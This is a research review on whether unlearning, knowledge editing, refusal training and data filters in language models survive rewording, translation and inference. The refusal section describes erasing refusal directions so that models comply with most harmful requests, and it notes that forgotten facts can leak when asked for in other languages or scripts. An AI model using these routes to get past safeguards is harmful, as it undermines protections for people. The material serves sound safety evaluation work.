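One test combined two questions from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, into a single prompt. One question was about an author to be forgotten and the other about an author to be retained. A model that had never trained on the first author made up an answer about that author and answered the other question correctly. Unlearned models tended to treat both authors the same way. One refused to answer either question, while another answered both correctly.

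Their second change was to harmless questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They replaced one wrong answer option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the texts used to unlearn hazardous biology. This shouldn't affect anyone who knows the right answer, and the original model generally did slightly better with the new option. After unlearning with RMU, which scrambles representations of the forgotten subject, overall accuracy dropped by 28% to near chance. The unlearned model had kept the knowledge but couldn't use it when a single term from the forgotten subject appeared.

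Thaker and colleagues also showed that a method can score well on a benchmark while targeting something much narrower than the benchmark is meant to test. A string filter that blocked any question or answer containing the full name of an author to be forgotten scored at least 99.7% on TOFU's forget sets and 100% on the retained questions. It failed only on an item that gave just the surname.

An early version of another method, ECO, used a classifier to recognise hazardous questions in WMDP. The testing software put a heading naming the subject before each question, and only the harmless subjects had "college" in their names. The classifier had learned to detect that word. Without the headings, its accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing.

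### Scoring the worst case

Later studies ask each question in several ways. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every version of the question. If *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 when the model answers question *i* correctly in wording *j*, and 0 otherwise, then the worst-case score for *N* questions is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ.

Averaging results over several wordings can hide much of what a model still knows. If a model reveals each of 100 facts in exactly one of five wordings, the average rate is 20%, but the worst-case rate, which counts a fact as revealed if any wording elicits it, is 100%. *Cascade* (2026) asks for each TOFU fact the model was meant to forget in five kinds of prompt but reports the average over the five. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) explains that one successful wording is enough to show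 that the knowledge is present, while an average measures how robust the model is to changes in phrasing.

Singh and colleagues wrote 100 questions about lesser-known historical events, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland, and had language models paraphrase each one 15 times. They also tested the paraphrases with a few answered questions on related topics placed first, which encourages a model to respond. For RMU, the worst-case score was 43 points higher than the score on the original questions alone.

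Part of this increase comes from giving the model more chances, because the score can only rise as testers add wordings. Lucky guesses aren't a serious problem here, since the answers are specific names, dates and places, but they would be for the yes-or-no questions in TOFU. The original model's score also rose by 31 points, so it helps to compare each unlearned model with the original. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, a model unlearned with NPO scored 24% on single questions, against 61% for the original model. In the worst case over the original wording and nine paraphrases, it scored 50% against 79%. The unlearned model therefore kept 40% of the original model's score on single questions and 64% in the worst case.

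Even one paraphrase can change the result. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) paraphrased TOFU's questions about two forgotten authors. The original model's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 50%, so it had partly learned the facts in the wording of its training examples. After unlearning with a method called PDU, accuracy instead rose from 8% to 37%. With BLUR, it rose from 36% to 49%, almost the same as the original model's accuracy on the paraphrases. The test used only 40 questions, but the differences are large. Methods tuned to remove almost all of the original answers stayed at 2.5% or below on the paraphrases.

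Poor results on paraphrases may therefore mean that the method hasn't made the model forget enough, whatever unit it targets. But success on the original questions doesn't guarantee success on paraphrases. In Singh and colleagues' tests on RWKU, a method that combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on other text scored 0% on the single questions and 22% in the worst case.

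How well unlearning holds also depends on the kind of paraphrase. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), changes to modal verbs left the most access to forgotten facts in English.

### Training on paraphrases

If narrow examples cause these failures, adding paraphrases to the forget set should help, but the evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues tried to remove the same facts using the original training sentence, one new wording or several new wordings, then tested the models on unseen paraphrases. They measured selectivity with a score that is 0.5 when the targeted and retained facts fade at the same rate and higher when the targeted facts fade faster.

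Three models had learned facts about invented people, each fact in one wording. Gradient ascent on the original sentences scored between 0.52 and 0.59, and using several paraphrases raised the scores slightly for all three models, to between 0.61 and 0.63. The original text worked better than paraphrases on an extended version of TOFU, and slightly better when the models had learned the facts from paragraphs that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep.

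Singh and colleagues trained some models for 60 passes through the original questions and others for ten passes through a set that also contained five paraphrases of each question, so the amount of training was the same. Adding paraphrases lowered the worst-case score from 19% to 12% for RMU but raised it from 3% to 6% for NPO. Their own method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" to the forget-set questions and to keep its original output on the rest. It scored 0% with or without paraphrases, so the choice of method mattered more than the variety of the examples. For NPO, paraphrases mainly reduced the damage, raising accuracy on related questions from 14% to 45%.

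### Too narrow a unit or too few kinds of example

The evidence suggests that when refusal training fails on reworded requests, the cause is mostly the choice of training examples. Developers wanted models to refuse harmful requests in any tense, and adding a few hundred past-tense examples greatly reduced the failures without changing what the training targeted. String filters fail because of their target, since adding sentences to the list doesn't help with new paraphrases.

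It is harder to tell what unlearning has targeted, because a method that removes knowledge weakly can look like one that removes it only for certain wordings. Some evidence suggests that unlearning partly targets the form of the examples. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten knowledge came back much faster when researchers fine-tuned on texts with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material than when they used texts structured like the test questions.

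An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the unit and the examples independently. Researchers would try to remove five facts about each of several invented people, using four forget sets:

| | One wording per fact | Many wordings per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Only the five facts | A | B |
| Everything about the person | C | D |

The researchers would train all four models by the same method and for the same amount, then compare them at equal levels of damage to unrelated knowledge. They would ask about the five facts using kinds of rewording that none of the forget sets contained. If B leaked much less than A but C didn't, the examples would be the cause. If C leaked less than A but B didn't, the unit would be too narrow. If all four leaked about equally, the likely cause would be the unlearning method itself.

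## Whether interventions hold when the language changes

If a user translates a request into another language, an English blocklist catches only the names and technical terms that are spelled alike in both languages. An intervention on a fact, a concept or a kind of request should still work if the model handles that target similarly in every language. Experiments on unlearning, editing and refusal suggest that models only partly do this.

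### Forgetting in 174 languages

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* has the widest of these tests, a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script. The paper fine-tuned three small models on facts in one language, applied an unlearning method in that language, then asked about the same facts in the other languages. It varied the language of the question and the language of the answer separately.

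They measure what survives as residual access. Let *p*(FT) be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the correct answer, *p*(U) the probability after unlearning, and *p*(O) the probability in a comparison model that never learned the fact. Then

*R* = (*p*(U) − *p*(O)) / (*p*(FT) − *p*(O)).

Suppose the probability for Russian questions is 0.60 before unlearning and 0.40 afterwards, and the comparison model gets 0.10 by guessing. Then *R* = 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, so the model has kept 60% of its access to the fact. The researchers call the lost share, 1 − *R* = 0.4, removal.

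They applied three methods to models that had each learned the facts in a single language. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and RMU scrambles the model's representations of the forget set.

| Method | Removal in the unlearning language | Removal, only the question translated | Removal, question and answer translated | Access left in the worst language |
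|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

RMU looks perfect in the language used for unlearning, but when both question and answer were in another language, it removed only 63.5% of the model's access to the targeted knowledge on average. In the worst language, the model kept 75.4% of its access. GradDiff's figure of 110.5% means it made the correct answers less likely than in a model that had never learned them, which is a sign of damage.

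Some of the weak spots were widely spoken languages. Russian kept the most access in 27 of the 70 RMU models the researchers compared, and English in ten. However, these figures describe the probability of a correct answer supplied by the tester, which a model may not write unprompted. In nearly half of the other languages, the fine-tuned models had little access to the facts in the first place.

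### Scripts and sentence forms

An intervention meant to remove a fact can suppress it in one script but leave it accessible in another, even within the same language. In one example, Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet were used to make a model forget an invented author's genre. The probability of the correct answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The pattern appeared with both SimNPO and RMU across two families of models, and also when the forgetting was done in Devanagari and tested in the Latin alphabet.

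The benchmark also includes up to 25 versions of each English question, one of them an unchanged control. The changes range from a different word ending to rearranged clauses. Only nine types of change had enough examples to rank by how accessible they left the answer. Changes to modal verbs ranked first after unlearning, but they had also ranked first before it, and only 28 questions used them. Five other types moved up the ranking after unlearning. The two highest of these were rearranging main and subordinate clauses and changing the form of the sentence, for example by replacing "What is" with "Tell me".

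### Choosing the languages for unlearning

The obvious remedy is to unlearn in every language, but this requires a translated forget set for each one and can damage the model. In a second set of experiments, the researchers taught models the same facts in six languages and used SimNPO with forget examples in some or all of them. Averaged over nine models, the results were:

| Forget examples | Answers that reveal the whole fact | Gibberish | Loss of probability on retained facts |
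|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three languages | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six languages | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Using all six languages instead of English alone caused little further loss of retained facts but produced more than five times as much gibberish. Three well-chosen languages achieved most of the benefit.

To choose them, the researchers developed a method called COVER, which needs only harmless questions and their translations. For each question, it measures how similar the model's representation is to that of its translation, then subtracts the similarity to the closest unrelated question. The average is the margin *M*(*s*, *t*) between a source language *s* and another language *t*. A large margin means that the model represents the two languages alike. The simplest version scores a set *S* of source languages by

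*F*(*S*) = average over *t* outside *S* of max *M*(*s*, *t*) for *s* in *S*.

Suppose that English has margins of 0.30 with Russian and 0.10 with Chinese, Spanish has 0.28 and 0.08, and Japanese has 0.05 and 0.25. A pair's score is the average of its higher margin with Russian and its higher margin with Chinese. English and Japanese score (0.30 + 0.25)/2 = 0.275, while English and Spanish score (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20. Spanish has a higher total than Japanese but adds nothing to English's score, because English has a higher margin with both languages. This may explain why the three languages that worked best individually often made a poor combination.

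The full version of COVER also learns from the results of earlier unlearning runs. On new sets of facts, it reduced average residual access in the unused languages by 7.8% to 27.3%, compared with an average choice of three languages. For two of the three models, it picked the same languages as the simple formula. The gains were smaller on real news documents with human translations, at 6.1% and 2.6% for questions about how a document begins. The models also wrote worse text about the documents they were meant to remember.

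### Why forgetting transfers only in part

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented authors in one language, then trained it in the same or another language to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answers. They tried every combination of five languages and asked about the facts again after this training. The table shows how many points the model lost, on a scale of 0 to 100, when they asked in the language in which it had learned the facts.

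| Learned in (score before) | Unlearned in English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | 90 | 17 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| German (90) | 41 | 86 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Turkish (99) | 55 | 29 | 95 | 16 | 17 |
| Russian (95) | 10 | 11 | 3 | 90 | 6 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 | −2 | −6 | −2 | 77 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting transfers best between languages that share a script and a family. Script may have mattered more than family. English examples removed more than half of what the model had learned in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, and only about a tenth of what it had learned in Russian, which is distantly related to English but uses Cyrillic.

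The researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers, where the languages share representations, stayed largely intact. Most of the change was in later layers, which turn those representations into words of a particular language. Much of the knowledge also remained, since an intervention while the model was running, with no further training, recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma.

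Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, report that a method called UNLEARN does act on the shared part. It finds directions in the weights that encode the targeted facts and removes them. Removing the directions that several languages had in common made the models forget the facts in all those languages. Removing directions specific to one language mainly affected that language. The six other methods tested failed the test of forgetting even in English, so their failures in other languages are weak evidence about the effect of changing the language.

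Forgetting transferred better between languages in newer models such as Llama 4 than in older ones such as Llama 3. Transfer to each held-out language also improved when Lizzo and Heck unlearned in all the other languages together. Even with UNLEARN, forgetting did not always transfer to another script. In Lizzo and Heck's *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a Llama 3 model that had unlearned facts in English passed the test in Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi but failed it in Hindi written in Devanagari.

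### Forgetting that spreads too far

Unlearning can also remove a fact in languages where the model should keep it. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.1 (eight billion weights) facts about recent events in ten languages. They then unlearned facts in one language with six methods, and tested whether each method could remove a fact from every language or from that language only. Few developers would want the second result, but it tests whether they can control how far unlearning spreads.

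None of the six methods achieved the second goal. In the languages where the model was supposed to remember, the original model scored 0.807 and the best unlearned model scored 0.179, on a scale of 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with the correct answer.

Shao and colleagues also describe forgetting as incomplete under the first goal, because scores stayed higher in the other languages than in the one used for unlearning. However, their comparison model, which had never learned the facts, scored 0.208, while every method averaged 0.164 or lower in the other languages. This weakens the claim, because the models had on average forgotten more than enough by that standard. But the averages hide large differences between pairs of languages. With one method, a model that unlearned in Bengali still scored 0.519 in English, while one that unlearned in English scored 0.009 in Bengali.

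Much of this forgetting came from general damage to the models. They were supposed to remember a matching set of facts, such as details of a different hurricane in the same season, but their score on these facts in other languages fell from 0.763 to 0.433 or lower. A standard reading test didn't always reveal the damage. One method that ruined recall of the matching facts lowered reading accuracy only from 81% to 79%.

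These results seem to conflict with the six-language experiments in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. English was the best single language for unlearning in eight of the nine models tested there, but unlearning in English still left 64% to 77% of access in the other five languages. Both studies used SimNPO and taught the facts in every language they tested. The results probably differ because of when training stopped. *Linguistic Loopholes* stopped training as soon as a model had lost 95% of its access in the unlearning language, while Shao and colleagues' models were damaged much more. The same method can therefore seem to spread too little or too much depending on how long it runs.

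### Edited facts

Knowledge editing transfers poorly between distant languages. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) edited Llama 3.1 in English and tested it in four other languages. After AlphaEdit changed facts from CounterFact, the model preferred the new answer 97% of the time in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. Guessing would score about 50%. Transfer is harder to judge for MEMIT and ROME because they did badly on the same facts in English.

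Verma and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. A question in another language receives the English correction *r*₁ multiplied by a factor *α*, which depends on how similar the question's key is to the English key, as with edits that spread to similar subjects. For ROME at the layer they edited, *α* averaged 0.21 for German and 0.025 for Hindi, so almost none of the correction reached Hindi questions.

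The correction may also point the wrong way. Let *r*₂ be the correction that an edit made directly in the other language would produce. Split it into a part along the English correction, *γr*₁, and a part *q* at right angles to it. The relative squared error is then

‖*r*₂ − *αr*₁‖² / ‖*r*₁‖² = (*γ* − *α*)² + ‖*q*‖² / ‖*r*₁‖².

For Hindi, the averages were *γ* = 0.231 and ‖*q*‖/‖*r*₁‖ = 0.901. The first term is therefore about 0.04 and the second about 0.81, so roughly 95% of the error lies in directions that rescaling the English edit cannot correct.

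Training the model to represent the languages more similarly raised *α* for Hindi from 0.025 to 0.618, but ROME's success rate in Hindi barely changed, from 49.6% to 50.2%. The success rate rose in Urdu and Chinese but fell in German. The training also made the model worse at reasoning in every language.

This doesn't prove that the model stores each fact separately by language. ROME finds its correction by a search that could reach many different solutions, so two corrections may differ even if either would work. The size of the error was also only weakly related to how much worse an English edit did than a native one. Verma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out shared representations, since the layer an edit changes may not be where the model stores the fact.

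*CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) found a similar separation using 1,010 facts written first in Chinese, many about Chinese history and literature. After 1,000 Chinese edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 scored 63% on the new answers in Chinese and 20% in English. After English edits, it scored 75% in English and 44% in Chinese. With another method, PMET, it scored about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English whichever language the edits were in. These are probably close to an unedited model's scores, so the 44% probably doesn't indicate partial transfer.

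Editing each fact in both languages worked almost as well as editing it in either one alone, with scores of 63% in Chinese and 73% in English. The Chinese and English edits changed the model's internal activity in nearly perpendicular directions, and the changes added together. Developers who need a correction to hold in several languages can therefore make it in each of them, though this requires more edits.

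However, *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that facts edited in one language with its method, LangEdit, can carry over to languages that the edits didn't use.

### Refusal in other languages

Refusal training often fails in languages where models have had little training. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages. Llama 3.1 (eight billion weights) complied with 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

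Models nevertheless seem to use largely the same mechanism to refuse in different languages. When Wang and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from English prompts and erased it while the models answered in other languages, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in all of them. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in languages where the models had previously refused. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel. But outside English, the models often represented harmful and harmless requests too similarly, so harmful requests didn't trigger refusal strongly enough.

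Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests in each language.

| Direction erased | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
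| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English direction worked everywhere, and the Belarusian one nearly so. Because compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already so high, Ivanova measured each effect as a share of the possible increase:

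Δ = (*c*(after) − *c*(before)) / (1 − *c*(before)).

For the English direction, this is about 0.81 in Bashkir and 0.89 in Tajik. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably change refusal in any language. The table supports a weaker claim, since erasing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, or 63% of the possible increase. The two directions may be weak because the model seldom refused in Bashkir or Tajik, so there was little refusal to detect when calculating them.

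Strengthening the English direction also lowered compliance unevenly, to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. A shared mechanism can therefore protect some languages much better than others, depending on how well the model recognises harm in each.

Ivanova tested a single model on machine translations, which she checked using related languages rather than native knowledge. She counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as "compliance", so in languages the model handles badly, some compliant answers may be too confused to help anyone.

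### Data filters and classifiers

The experiments on unlearning, editing and refusal don't show how well data filters and classifiers built from English examples work on other languages, but they do suggest what could go wrong. For example, a list of English terms would miss most of a Russian virology paper, and a model that learned from the paper might then reveal its contents to people who ask in English.

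How much the model would reveal probably depends on the language of the answer. In the 174-language benchmark, fine-tuning on facts in one language raised the probability of a correct answer in that language by 0.82. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. An English speaker might therefore get more from the model by asking for the answer in Russian and translating it.

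Developers can add translated examples to a classifier's training data, as Anthropic does, or translate text into English before the classifier judges it, as Wang and colleagues did to score their models' answers. Translating first depends on a good translation, which is hardest to get in the languages where refusal is weakest.

### Shared or separate knowledge

If a model stores one copy of each fact for all languages, removing a fact in English should remove it in every language, and no method could limit forgetting to one language. If it stores a separate copy for each language, the fact would be forgotten only in the languages developers target. The languages may also share a copy but use different routes to express it, in which case unlearning in English would block the English route and leave the fact in place.

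An experiment could distinguish these by teaching some models invented facts in English only and others the same facts in English and Russian. Researchers would unlearn the facts in English until every model had lost the same amount of access to them in English, then measure how much access remained in Russian. They would also have to test the models on unrelated facts in Russian, because general damage to a model can look like unlearning that transferred from English.

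| How the model holds a fact | Access left in Russian, learned in English only | Access left in Russian, learned in both |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, which unlearning removes | Low | Low |
| A separate copy for each language | Low | High |
| One copy, which unlearning hides only in English | High | High |

The benchmark's SimNPO results look most like the second row. Models that had learned the facts in one language kept about 18% of their access to them in other languages, while models that had learned them in six languages kept most of it after unlearning in English. But the two experiments used different languages and training sets. Xiang and colleagues' findings on the later layers also fit the third row better. Lizzo and Heck found both shared and language-specific directions, which suggests that models may well combine all three.

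The same test would also have to cover facts that models learned before fine-tuning. Most of these studies used invented people and translated questions, and Lizzo and Heck caution that a model may represent real personal information from its original training differently. A fact that appeared in thousands of training documents in many languages could be more widely shared between those languages, or stored in more separate copies.

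## Whether removed facts can be inferred from what remains

A model that has lost the triple *aspirin, effect, reduced clotting* can infer it from two premises it still encodes, about aspirin's effect on platelets and the role of platelets in clots. The fact also has consequences. For example, doctors may tell a patient to stop taking aspirin before surgery because it makes bleeding harder to control. If a developer edited the triple so that aspirin promotes clotting, the model's reason for that advice would have to change too.

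### Consequences of an edit

Early tests of knowledge editing mostly checked paraphrases of the new fact and a few facts that should have stayed the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts one or two steps away from the edited fact. In the paper's main example, an edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince, and six criteria are used to test the model's answers about related facts.

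| Criterion | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
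| Preservation | Which other siblings does Prince have? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The two compositionality criteria differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. In the first, the model starts from Prince, uses the edit to find the sibling, then recalls the sibling's profession. In the second, it must identify Prince as the record label's founder before it can use the edit.

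Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, three editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, averaged between 38% and 66% on these questions. When ROME failed, the model repeated its old answer in only 20% to 27% of the cases they examined. In the rest, it gave no answer or a new wrong one, so the edit had disturbed the connected facts without correcting them. Edits to well-known subjects carried over to connected facts less well. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% for logical generalization on randomly chosen facts and 5.5% on popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has more connected facts to update.

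*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of triples, in which the object of each triple is the subject of the next. If an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. After edits with ROME, GPT-J could state every fact in the chain separately in 84.6% of cases, but it answered only 7.4% of the chained questions, even though a correct answer to any one of three phrasings was enough to pass.

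Some of this failure was present before editing. The unedited GPT-J could recall every fact in every chain but answered only 40.5% of the chained questions, so it was poor at combining facts.

Newer methods haven't solved the problem. Park and colleagues tested 100 single edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits. On the first kind of two-step question, AlphaEdit scored 48.2%, MEMIT 25.6% and their own method, SUIT, 49.7%. On the second kind, all three scored zero. This is surprising because MEMIT had scored 21.2% on the same kind of question in the original study, which tested it on GPT-2. The test's set-up may have contributed, but there is also good reason to expect the second kind to be harder.

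### Why an edit misses other routes

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the order in which a model recalls facts. Earlier research found that models tend to complete the first step of a two-step question in early layers and the second step in later ones.

Suppose ROME has been used to edit a model so that it places the Burj Khalifa in Spain, and a user asks which country has the world's tallest building. The edit is tied to the name "Burj Khalifa", which the question doesn't contain. If the model identifies the building only after the edited layer, it misses the edit, and later layers can still supply the original answer, the United Arab Emirates. He et al. call this problem "hopping too late".

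One study edited GPT-J at different depths and measured its accuracy on two-step questions. It separately tested whether the model retained facts about similar subjects.

| Layers edited | Edited fact is the first step | Edited fact is the second step | Similar subjects preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| Layer 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

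Copying the edit into six layers makes it available at more points in the chain, but it ruins the model's knowledge of similar subjects. Part of the gain may also be spurious. He and colleagues found that edited models tend to give the new answer whatever the question. When the edited fact is the second step, the new answer is also correct for the whole question, so a model that says "Spain" too readily scores higher.

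Developers can avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *RIPPLECOT* and also added five worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to the prompt. Vicuna-7B then answered 87.3% of MQuAKE's questions about invented changes, compared with 12.2% after edits with ROME. The worked examples came from the same benchmark, which probably raised the score.

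Written reasoning can also help an edited model, because once the model has written "Burj Khalifa", the name can trigger the correction. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-J's score after ROME edits from 7.4% to 19.9%. Current models that reason in writing may therefore apply edits better than these scores suggest. The same ability makes deletion less effective, because it lets a model infer a deleted fact from its premises.

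### Multi-hop questions after unlearning

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a fact that a model no longer states still affects its other answers. For example, one fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and a multi-hop question asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. The benchmark also covers five other reasoning structures, such as ruling out alternatives, or concluding that a premise is false because its consequence is false.

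Qian and colleagues measure forgetting as the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | False consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |

After NPO, the model lost most of its accuracy on direct questions but much less on elimination and false-consequence questions. After RMU, accuracy fell far more on elimination questions than on direct ones. Testing only one type of question therefore doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost on the others.

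The researchers then tried to recover the forgotten answers by sampling repeatedly, repeating key words from the question, or storing the weights at lower precision. For five of the six unlearning methods, recovery was higher on multi-hop questions than on direct ones in 38 of 45 comparisons (five methods, three models and three ways of recovering answers), but half of those 38 differences were smaller than five percentage points. For the sixth method, recovery was mostly higher on direct questions.

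These results are better evidence of suppression than of inference. Storing weights at lower precision gives a model no new facts, so any removed fact that returns was probably still in the weights. A model may also answer "Europe" because the name Louis Joseph sounds French. To test whether a model infers an answer from premises, researchers have to identify those premises, remove them, and check whether the model still gives the answer.

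### Unlearning the premises

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" if the model loses the target fact but keeps others that imply it. Deep unlearning, the stricter goal, requires that no chain of logical rules can derive the target fact from the facts that remain. Ideally, it removes as few other facts as possible.

In the Harry Potter books, Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. A model that has forgotten this can still infer it if it retains the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and presents a method called DUMIC, which searches the model for such supporting paths, checks that each implies the target fact, then chooses a set of facts whose removal would break them all.

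The choice is a minimum-cut problem. Each supporting fact costs as much to remove as the model is confident in it, and DUMIC looks for the cheapest set that includes at least one fact from every path. With invented confidences, the calculation might look like this:

| Path | Link to Ron | Link to Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Through Arthur | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Through Molly | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Removing both of Ginny's links gives a total of 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, lower than any other combination. The developer would remove these two facts from the model along with the target, so the model could no longer identify Ginny's parents. Nothing in the original request implies that the facts about Ginny's parents should be removed while those about Ron's are kept.

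Wang and colleagues measure a path's strength by the model's confidence in its least certain fact. If unlearning lowers that confidence from 0.7 to 0.21, the path scores 1 − 0.21/0.7 = 0.7. A path scores 1 if the model gets any fact on it wrong. They also checked how many answers about other nearby facts stayed the same. The table gives the results for NPO combined with ordinary training on material to keep.

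| Facts unlearned | Gemma4-31B, paths weakened | Gemma4-31B, nearby answers kept | Qwen3.5-27B, paths weakened | Qwen3.5-27B, nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 0.555 | 94.8% |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% | 0.947 | 61.3% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 0.883 | 89.1% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut weakened the paths almost as much as removing every supporting fact, and it did far less damage. On Gemma, the minimum cut left much of the support in place. The broadest option damaged Gemma but lowered its score on a standard test of general knowledge by less than two points, so that test would not have revealed the damage.

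The figures for nearby answers understate the damage because they leave out the supporting facts, so forgetting who Ginny's parents are wouldn't count. The score for weakened paths doesn't test whether the model can still infer the target. Unlearning the target alone also weakened the paths considerably, so forgetting spreads to some supporting facts even when they aren't targeted.

Finding every path is difficult. For the 100 facts with the most support, Wang and colleagues found an average of 14 valid paths per fact in Gemma and 26 in Qwen. A search of a reference graph built from the books found 28 and 32, respectively. Average path weakening on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search missed more paths for the additional facts.

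*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its method, NEDS, lowers the probability of the target answer while training the model to keep up to ten neighbouring facts. The paper scores forgetting from 0 to 1, with a higher score when the model's answer overlaps less with the correct one. On Llama 3 (eight billion weights), NPO scored 0.635 on direct questions, 0.406 on multi-hop questions and 0.209 on inverse questions, which start from the object and ask for the subject. NEDS scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.725 on the same three types of question.

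So a model can fail multi-hop questions even after training that protects facts related to the target. This helps if the aim is to stop the model from stating the target fact itself. It protects less well against inference, because a user can still ask the model for any premises among those related facts and draw the conclusion without its help.

### Inferring facts that no document states

Data filtering faces the same problem, because hints to a deleted fact may remain scattered across other training documents.

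*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this kind of inference with harmless facts. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and five places identified only by numbers, such as "City 50337". No training document named the five places, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from them. After about 5,000 examples per place, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. It did this without written reasoning or any distances in the prompt.

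In other tasks, models learned a coin's bias from individual flips and a mathematical function from input-output pairs. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training it on them. This suggests the model made the inference during training rather than when it answered.

The researchers caution that such inference was unreliable, and the model never learned some of the functions. The city experiment also made the task easier than it would be with ordinary training data. The model had already learned about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it, using thousands of examples relevant to the same question. Hints about a censored laboratory method would be rarer and wouldn't share a label. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, and both models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence that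 current models would fail.

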